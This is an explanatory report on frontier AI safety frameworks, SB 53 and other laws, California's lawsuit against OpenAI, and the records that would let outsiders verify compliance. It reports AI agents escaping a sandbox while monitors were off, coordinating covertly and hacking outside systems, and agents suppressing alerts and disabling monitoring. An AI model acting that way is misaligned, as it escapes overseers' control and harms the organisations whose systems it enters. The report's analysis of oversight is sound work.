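The duty to comply is the biggest change. Before 2026, a company that broke its framework risked its reputation, and outsiders had to make their case from public documents. Now an attorney general can demand internal documents. But the state can enforce only what the company wrote, and a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is nearly as hard to enforce in court as it is to judge from outside. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 requires little, since a company only has to adopt a "voluntary safety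 plan" of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

The rule on changes is also lenient, because it gives companies 30 days to publish them. A company could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new wording on 10 March, and still comply by publishing the change and its reasons on 31 March. For the three weeks after the release, anyone who checked the model against the published framework would have used the wrong text. Anthropic's voluntary promise is stricter. It commits to publishing a new version of its RSP no later than the day it takes effect. OpenAI gives itself the full 30 days for its legal framework.

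### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Unlike SB 53, the Code commits signatories to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Leaving that judgement to the company weakens the rule. Under SB 53, California could enforce such a rule only if the company had written it into its framework.

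Signatories must record each change to their framework and the reasons for it, and give the EU's AI Office the updated text within five business days. They must also check at least once a year whether they have followed the framework. OpenAI promises to write a plan to correct any failure it finds. The EU's fines can be much larger than California's. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

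New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's SB 53, requiring large developers to publish a framework and keep to it. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. These could fill the largest gap in the other state laws, which rely on companies to describe their own compliance until an attorney general investigates. Auditors who can see dated internal records could establish when a company first knew of a worrying test result. But if they check only the framework that a company publishes to satisfy the law, they won't look at promises made elsewhere, which include some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's most demanding ones.

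### One framework for the law and another for everything else

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It kept the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy that can go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and names it as its framework under both SB 53 and the European Code. OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework.

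The two OpenAI documents overlap, but several promises appear in only one of them.

| Subject | Frontier Governance Framework (binding under SB 53) | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model whose remaining risk is too high | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Halting development of a Critical model | No such rule | Required until OpenAI has specified adequate standards |
| Misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model at High in cybersecurity | No such rule | Required |
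| Lowering safeguards because of a rival | Not mentioned | Allowed, if OpenAI publicly acknowledges it |
| Loss of control | A risk category with three tiers | Covered only in part, under AI self-improvement |
| Size of the harm | Includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

The legal document covers smaller catastrophes and more kinds of risk than the voluntary one. But the halt rule, which would be the most burdensome for OpenAI to follow, is only in the voluntary document. The closest equivalent in the legal one is a statement that a model "may be approved for continued development" if its remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI would not approve a model with an unacceptable risk, but OpenAI doesn't say so and sets no point at which work must stop.

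In the dispute over Astra, California would struggle to prove that OpenAI had failed to comply with its framework under SB 53, even if internal records showed that the company ignored its halt rule in August 2026, because the rule isn't in that framework. Nor are the misalignment safeguards at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex accusation, which The Midas Project made in February, before the Frontier Governance Framework existed. If OpenAI did the same thing with a new model today, the complaint would have a weaker legal basis.

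A lawyer for the state could argue that the voluntary promises are binding too. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that this document and the Preparedness Framework "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs releases. But it also distinguishes its internal practices from current legal requirements. No court has ruled on whether the voluntary promises are binding.

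Anthropic's clearest example is the pause pledge, which it removed in February 2026, almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law would have required Anthropic to justify the change if the RSP had been its legal framework, but Anthropic had a separate compliance framework, and the duty applied to that document. Anthropic still explained the rewrite at length. The RSP, which is voluntary, also contains its current promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead or if all the relevant rivals are careful. Anthropic made those promises two months after the compliance framework first appeared.

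### Does the practice minimise the companies' duties?

Critics accuse the companies of keeping their legally enforceable commitments to a minimum while getting public credit for the rest. A customer or recruit who reads that OpenAI will halt development at the Critical threshold is unlikely to check which of two similar documents carries a legal penalty.

OpenAI says the documents are separate because they have different purposes. It says the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect practices that are still changing. The framework may therefore define catastrophe differently, and it doesn't depend on a legal threshold for computing power. The newer document applies the relevant parts of the framework to specific regulatory obligations. OpenAI had wanted the different sets of rules to fit together, and in a letter about California's plans,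 OpenAI (2025) asked the state to build the European Code and the company's testing agreements with the US government into any route to compliance. A single document for both California and Europe is consistent with that request.

SB 53 also gives companies a defensible reason to keep their binding and voluntary promises in separate documents. The law penalises a developer for failing to do what it wrote, but not for writing less. If every sentence in the Preparedness Framework carried a possible $1 million fine, OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise deleting the halt rule or surrounding it with exceptions. With a second document, a company can keep an ambitious promise as a voluntary one.

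That is a fair defence of having two documents, but it doesn't explain why a given promise belongs in the voluntary one. OpenAI has had a halt rule since 2023, so the rule is hardly an experiment. If the company intends to follow it, including it in the other document should carry little legal risk. Leaving it out suggests that OpenAI wants to remain free not to follow it, which outsiders should consider when judging how firm the promise is.

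SB 53's ban on misleading statements still covers what a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. If OpenAI knowingly broke the halt rule and then publicly claimed to have followed it, the claim might violate SB 53, even though the rule is in the voluntary document rather than the legal framework.

### Why SB 53 missed the July breach

Many people expected a frontier AI law to cover events like the break-in at Hugging Face. California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

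SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute lists four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

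Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds. The fourth kind comes closest, since the agents coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. But agents can break through a control without deceiving the people who run it. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, but the state would still have had to show both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe.

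Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the narrower law a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have been more likely to cover the breach because it would have required reports of incidents that raised the risk of severe harm, including those in which a model acted without a user's request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

The reporting threshold determines only whether OpenAI had to report the breach. OpenAI also had a separate duty to follow its framework. About six weeks before the attack, OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that its environments "are continuously monitored" and that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". Sandboxing means running a model in a closed environment, and restricted egress means limiting its connections to the outside. In July, agents escaped from such an environment while the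 monitors that read their reasoning weren't running.

These two sentences are the best basis for arguing that OpenAI broke its legal framework, but the argument has problems. OpenAI did restrict outgoing connections, and the agents got around the restrictions. It also had ordinary security monitoring, which produced an alert on 27 June. The sentence about sandboxes appears in a list of measures against dishonest insiders, so OpenAI could say the sentence describes protection against theft of the weights. The most serious problem is the framework's scope. OpenAI says its processes for assessing and reducing risk cover models it has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight. It attributes the attack mainly to a research model it never intended to release, and it doesn't specify when internal models are covered.

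Under SB 53, a developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The phrase "in some cases" in OpenAI's framework addresses those risks in little detail. A regulator might therefore have a stronger case that the framework was inadequate than that OpenAI failed to follow it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision. Neither the caption nor the state's opening account of the case mentions SB 53, and press reports of the two claims describe no accusation under it.

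SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice, so the state could argue that a breach of SB 53 was one. According to the same report, California accuses OpenAI under this law of misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and of letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

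The older law fits these facts better. It doesn't require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it applies to OpenAI's assurances whether or not they were in its legal framework. It also lets California ask for more than a fine, and the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

California is asking for a fine of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, one four-hundredth of the maximum under SB 53. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. A court could instead count violations by the number of people misled, which might produce a far larger sum.

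### The statements California calls deceptive

According to California's complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight", with robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to keep models from breaking out and causing damage. The state says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. It also says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the complaint's opening summary doesn't name those policies.

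OpenAI's own account of the breach is useful evidence for California. Staff had seen warning signs since late May and let the test continue, so an assurance of constant oversight is hard to defend for those weeks. But OpenAI's March 2026 description of monitoring its coding agents could be accurate even though nobody was watching the hacking tests properly. To prove deception, California will therefore need statements that a reasonable reader would think covered tests like these.

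The state also relies on later disclosures. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, Bonta pointed to OpenAI's discovery, reported in early October, that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures support the claim that the danger is continuing, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI knew its statements before July were false, because it may have learned these things afterwards.

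The complaint differs from OpenAI's published account on how the company discovered the attack. California writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, but in its technical report, OpenAI credited an alert in its own systems. The difference doesn't help OpenAI much, since it learned of the attack days late in both versions, but only in OpenAI's version did its monitoring play a part in the discovery.

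OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself, and that they aren't 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a website it wasn't supposed to reach. Loss of control was frequent, but how dangerous it usually was will remain unclear until OpenAI or the state publishes the list.

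California may not have the list of incidents, since it accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all those the company knows about. Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September, and says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward, which suggests that it still lacks evidence it wants.

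### A nuisance claim needs no broken promise

The second claim, public nuisance, doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said. Under California law, a public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people, like a factory that pollutes a town's air. California argues that unsafe testing harms everyone who relies on connected computers, and that the possible harm outweighs the social value of testing this way.

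The outcome of this claim would therefore not show whether OpenAI kept its commitments. The claim is also less certain than the one about deception, because the state must apply a law usually associated with pollution and blocked roads to a set of separate computer break-ins, most of which the public knows little about. The state's best argument is that the danger is shared, since no one outside OpenAI could predict which system an escaped agent would enter next.

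### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

According to KPBS, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that all the big AI labs have found. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. He also told the Associated Press that since the breach OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions.

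He is right that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. Anthropic took longer to notice its earliest break-in, and KPBS notes that Meta has also found its AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. That is a reason for California to look at the other companies too, but it doesn't answer the accusation that OpenAI deceived people, which depends on what it told them about its own tests. OpenAI's reports since July better answer the state's demand for future changes, because a court might see less need to order safeguards the company has already adopted, but they don't show that its earlier assurances were accurate.

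Pusateri promised cooperation, but California alleges obstruction, and the two can't both be the whole truth. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's description of the subpoena responses, but OpenAI has not published what it handed over. The company may have legitimate reasons to redact messages to the organisations its agents broke into, since some of them may not want the public to know about the break-ins. A court, unlike outsiders, can inspect the unredacted copies.

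The state's allegations remain unproven, and no court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported the suit. Even if California wins on both claims, the court might not settle whether OpenAI broke its published framework, because it can decide both without interpreting that document.

### No finding of a breach so far

No regulator or court is publicly known to have found that a company broke its frontier safety framework. The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of doing so under SB 53, first over GPT-5.3-Codex and then over the missing risk tiers in later system cards. OpenAI denies both accusations. When Fortune asked in February about the first one, the California Attorney General's Office said it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the office said the state was also monitoring the AI industry's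 compliance with California laws, but it didn't name SB 53 or another company in that sentence.

Other states have put pressure on OpenAI without making such a finding. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of attorneys general who wanted answers about the July breach. Separately, at least eight states had sued the company over harm to ChatGPT's users. At the federal level, the accord that major AI companies signed with the White House is nonbinding. A comprehensive AI bill is still before Congress, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026).

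The lack of a finding is weak evidence that the companies complied. When California sued, SB 53 had been in force for less than 11 months, the European Commission had been able to impose fines for less than four months, and New York's law had not taken effect. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a watchdog that believes it has found a breach can complain but can't bring the case itself. An investigation could also end without charges, and the public might never learn about it.

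## Which records let outsiders check compliance

SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but it doesn't provide for inspections. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. All three depend on a record reaching someone outside the company, and how much a record proves depends largely on who controls it.

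### What companies publish about themselves

A system card is most credible where its results reflect badly on the company that wrote it. xAI had no reason to invent a dishonesty rate above its own limit, so critics could rely on the figure. Favorable results are weaker evidence, because the company chose which tests to run and which results to publish. Similarly, a company's admission in a changelog that it loosened a rule is more credible than its claim that an edit was minor.

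Anthropic's Risk Reports should contain more admissions than a system card. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to discuss in each report any safety goals it missed and noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from how it had described them. The company must also review its decisions to use powerful models internally between reports, which outsiders rarely hear about, and assess whether those decisions still look reasonable.

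Anthropic may redact the public version to meet legal duties, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from attackers or preserve people's privacy. The policy introduces these reasons with "include but are not limited to", so Anthropic can redact for other reasons too.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so it could show that Anthropic finished a Risk Report on time but not that the report's conclusions were right. The policy doesn't say that Anthropic will publish the review's findings.

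### Anthropic's list of its own shortfalls

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic published a list of four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy's "full letter":

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
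- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, meaning techniques that bring out a model's full ability.
- In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth in the model's scale.

Weak elicitation matters more than the delay. One of the missing techniques was best-of-N, in which testers let a model try a task several times and count its best attempt. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a dangerous task on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who can recognise a working answer would keep trying, so a test with one attempt could make a dangerous model look safe.

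Anthropic judged that the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low and that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It had disclosed the weak elicitation in an internal Capability Report, which outsiders couldn't read. Outsiders also can't tell whether the published list of shortfalls is complete.

The next version of the policy, published at the same time, relaxed some requirements that Anthropic had missed. It doubled the testing interval to six months. Anthropic wrote that its techniques couldn't predict a scaling buffer with confidence, and changed the policy to acknowledge this. Anthropic did not excuse the weak elicitation, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

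Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the longer interval, since the three extra days had produced better tests and a rushed test can miss a danger. But one of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed "more flexibility". If a company loosens a rule each time it fails to meet one, its compliance record will improve even if its conduct stays the same. Outsiders can check for this by comparing a company's list of shortfalls with the next version of its policy.

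### Reviewers who see more than the public

Anthropic's policy also provides for external reviews of its Risk Reports. The reviewer receives a version redacted only as needed for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the report's reasoning and says whether the public redactions are justified and whether any are relevant to its disagreements with Anthropic. It can't reveal confidential information, but it may criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review.

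The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors must also not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also says reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success. That condition is weak, because an organisation that earned 90% of its income from AI companies could still meet it.

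Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to get such a review only in narrow circumstances, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request one for any report. METR has reviewed several of the reports over the past year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A favourable review is better evidence than Anthropic's own assessment, but a reviewer who works mainly from a report depends on what Anthropic put in it.

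METR saw more for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), which covers four companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning they write before answering, and information about how it monitored its own use of AI. But the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, so if the public report doesn't mention a weakness at a company, readers can't conclude that METR found none.

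METR also investigated the Hugging Face breach. In its August 2026 report, it counted about 1,200 agents, more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. The public can have more confidence in these numbers because METR examined the evidence as well as OpenAI. But METR studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The public still relies mainly on OpenAI's own account for information about the staff who let the test continue.

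Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) that such tests could not have caught the breach, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its internal systems, or what staff do when a monitor finds something.

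### Have the embedded evaluators started work?

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a team of evaluators from METR access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), but described much of the work as still to come. Apollo, one of the four, did not say when its work would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

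The terms also differ. The table draws on Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) for METR and on UA.News and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) for Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access to information | On a par with Anthropic's own risk evaluators, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods |
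| Access to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto it, but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can limit the evidence that Apollo publishes, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on the limits | METR may say whether it thinks the redactions were justified | Apollo may explain how the limits affect its conclusions |

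Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that nobody looked at a serious alert for two hours, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't get the log, the public won't learn about the delay. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is useful but much less informative.

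Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He is right about the access, since an employee's access isn't normally limited to an agreed list of claims. OpenAI says the arrangement supports its commitments under the White House accord, which called for independent assessments but not employee-level access. It also calls the arrangement a first phase. OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's pledge, but the pledge has no known deadline, so it is too early to call it broken. If the later phases have the same limits, that conclusion will be hard to avoid.

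The other three organisations have different tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

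These assessments concern how models behave and how well OpenAI's tests and monitors work. They could show that a safeguard is weak without establishing whether OpenAI kept a promise about it. To establish that, an evaluator would also need dated records of what OpenAI's leaders knew and decided.

### Who the evaluators depend on

An evaluator inside a company can see more, but needs the company's permission to return. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

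Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, compares the evaluation of AI companies to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The fund would make evaluators less financially dependent on any one company, but each company would still decide which evaluators get access unless the law removed that choice.

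An evaluator's independence depends at least as much on editorial control as on money. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September urging companies to use evaluators who keep full control over what they publish. Among Anthropic's evaluators, METR can publish without permission, while SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's approval. Readers should find out which terms applied before they treat a favourable review as independent.

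### Reports that only governments see

*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) states that an incident report under SB 53 must include the nature and date of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model.

Companies usually have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, but the report doesn't have to include the discovery date. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the breach 54 days after it happened. If a report on such a case gave only the date of the breach, even an official who read it couldn't tell whether the company had reported on time.

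The public can't read these reports because the law exempts them from public records requests. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, though according to CalMatters (2025), even legislators and the governor may get redacted versions. Some secrecy is reasonable because a report might describe a weakness that attackers could still use. There is less reason for it once the company has fixed the problem, and little reason to hide the date of a report.

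The European Code of Practice requires more, according to a November 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of companies' practices. After an incident, a signatory must give the authorities a timeline and describe the harm, the chain of events and the root cause. Its first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. It must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the records for at least five years, so regulators could use them to check when a company knew about a problem, even years later.

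The institute found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also promised to alert governments voluntarily, but it found no such promises at OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, and Claude Opus 4 met that condition in May 2025. A dated copy of the notice would show whether Anthropic kept this promise, but only Anthropic and the recipient would have one.

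### What lawsuits bring out

Court filings can reveal what a company told the authorities in private. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control but had acknowledged more than 80 to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers are right and cover the same kind of incident, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents.

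A complaint contains one side's allegations, so it proves little by itself. Emails and sworn statements are better evidence, and a judge's findings after both sides have responded are better still. The ruling in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon is useful because it sets out facts that neither side disputed. California's case against OpenAI hasn't reached that stage. The state says it still doesn't know the "true extent" of OpenAI's violations and blames the company's lack of transparency (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

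A court can order a company to hand over internal records, which an invited evaluator cannot do. But lawsuits are slow, they usually follow visible harm, and a judge may keep sensitive exhibits sealed. If the parties settle early, the most useful records may never become public.

### What employees can report

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has missed a deadline or ignored an alert. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic lets staff report possible violations anonymously or by name, and choose among recipients. If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect employees from retaliation and update the board every quarter.

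In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded version of its noncompliance policy, which also lets employees ask informally about a possible violation. This could matter a lot when rules are vague, because an employee who isn't sure that a delay breaks the policy may prefer to ask before accusing a colleague.

Outsiders may learn nothing from this process. If Anthropic confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board but only "may" tell the public. It could publish the number of reports it received and confirmed each year without identifying anyone. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, so they have another way to speak if the internal process fails.

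SB 53 adds some legal protections for whistleblowers. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, says the law provides a secure channel for concerns, protects internal reports and requires companies to post employees' rights at work. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed who qualifies for them.

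The final text covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who saw that an agent had disabled a monitor might not qualify, although other employment laws could still protect her. This is a serious gap, because people outside the safety team may be the first to notice that a company hasn't told that team everything.

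### What California still has to decide

SB 53 leaves much of this to the officials who carry it out. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort through information about incidents.

How detailed a framework has to be largely determines whether anyone can check that a company follows it. If California accepts OpenAI's wording that its legal framework covers internal models "in some cases", even a regulator with every internal record might be unable to tell whether OpenAI broke it. A list of OpenAI's models and their test results might be enough to check compliance if the company had to state which internal models the framework covers.

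California also needs a way to sort incidents by seriousness, so that reports of minor cases don't bury the serious ones.

Ziosi and colleagues support the law's approach of trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the state verifies their claims. They also say California must strengthen its ability to carry out evaluations and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of them have a professional interest in the outcome, since one now works at the Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at Transluce.

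California has begun to regulate AI evaluators. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. Auditors will have to register with the state, keep their reports for at least ten years and avoid auditing their own earlier work. Registration was due to become compulsory in 2029, though Newsom has since brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. The laws do not require AI companies to hire an auditor.

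On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations for compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The proposals, which aren't law yet, would also widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns in the Jefferson Public Radio report that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. His warning is a reason to specify which records an auditor must see, as well as requiring an audit.

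### Checking a 30-minute review

In August 2026, OpenAI promised that its staff would have about 30 minutes after a serious alert about an agent to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity. An outsider would need six records to verify that staff review every serious alert within 30 minutes.

| Record | What it would show | Does it exist? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of all serious alerts, with times | How many reviews should have happened | Almost certainly | Times for the alert of 20 September |
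| The paging log | When staff received each alert and responded | Almost certainly | The response time for the same alert |
| The reviewer's notes | Whether someone examined the evidence or only clicked a button | Unclear | Nothing |
| The time at which the activity stopped | Whether staff paused it when they should have | Almost certainly | The approximate time for the same run |
| The severity rules in force that day | Which alerts should have counted as serious | Presumably, since the monitors rate alerts | An example of a severe alert |
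| Records of the agents' actions, and a list of the monitored runs | What the monitors missed or rated too low | At least in part, since OpenAI is reviewing past activity | Accounts of selected incidents |

The complete list matters because a few good examples prove little. Suppose OpenAI had 200 serious alerts in three months, and staff reviewed 190 of them on time. An auditor who picked 20 at random would have about a one-in-three chance of picking only alerts that were reviewed on time. Software can compare the times of all 200 in seconds, so sampling makes sense only for reading the reviewers' notes, which takes longer.

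An auditor can't rely on the alert log alone, because agents inside OpenAI have been able to suppress alerts. A perfect log could mean that staff responded quickly or that the worst alerts never reached them. The auditor would have to compare the log with separate records of what the agents did, preferably ones that the agents couldn't change.

Instead of publishing these logs in full, OpenAI could publish the number of serious alerts each quarter, the share that staff reviewed within 30 minutes and the longest delay, and let an independent evaluator check these figures against the complete records. METR's agreement already includes monitoring records for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so METR may be able to do part of this check for that run. But its task under the agreement is to find misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI hasn't said that METR will measure how quickly staff respond.

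### The minimum record for each promise

To check most promises, outsiders need at least one record that only the company or its customer has. For every promise, they also need the wording that was in force at the time.

| Kind of promise | Minimum record | Who can see it now |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical limit on a model, such as xAI's limit on dishonest answers | A dated test result for the version released | Everyone, if the company publishes the result |
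| Safeguards before release | The date of the first worrying result, the date the safeguards were working, and an outside test of them | Mostly the company |
| Safeguards before internal use | The date and scale of the first internal use, and the assessment of the safeguards | The company, and embedded evaluators if their terms cover it |
| A halt in development | The dated decision on the model's rating, the written safety standard, and a log of training runs | The company |
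| A delay that depends on rivals | The company's dated assessment of its rivals, and its reasons for going ahead | The company, with some reasons in Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| A limit on what customers may do | The full contract and the usage logs | The customer, and sometimes the company |
| Human approval or monitoring | A complete log of requests or alerts, with the times and outcomes of the reviews | The company, or the customer if it runs the system |
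| A warning to a government or a victim | The date the company discovered the problem, and a dated copy of the warning | The company and the recipient, who may not know the date of discovery |
| Publication of a document | The document, with reliable evidence of when it appeared | Everyone |
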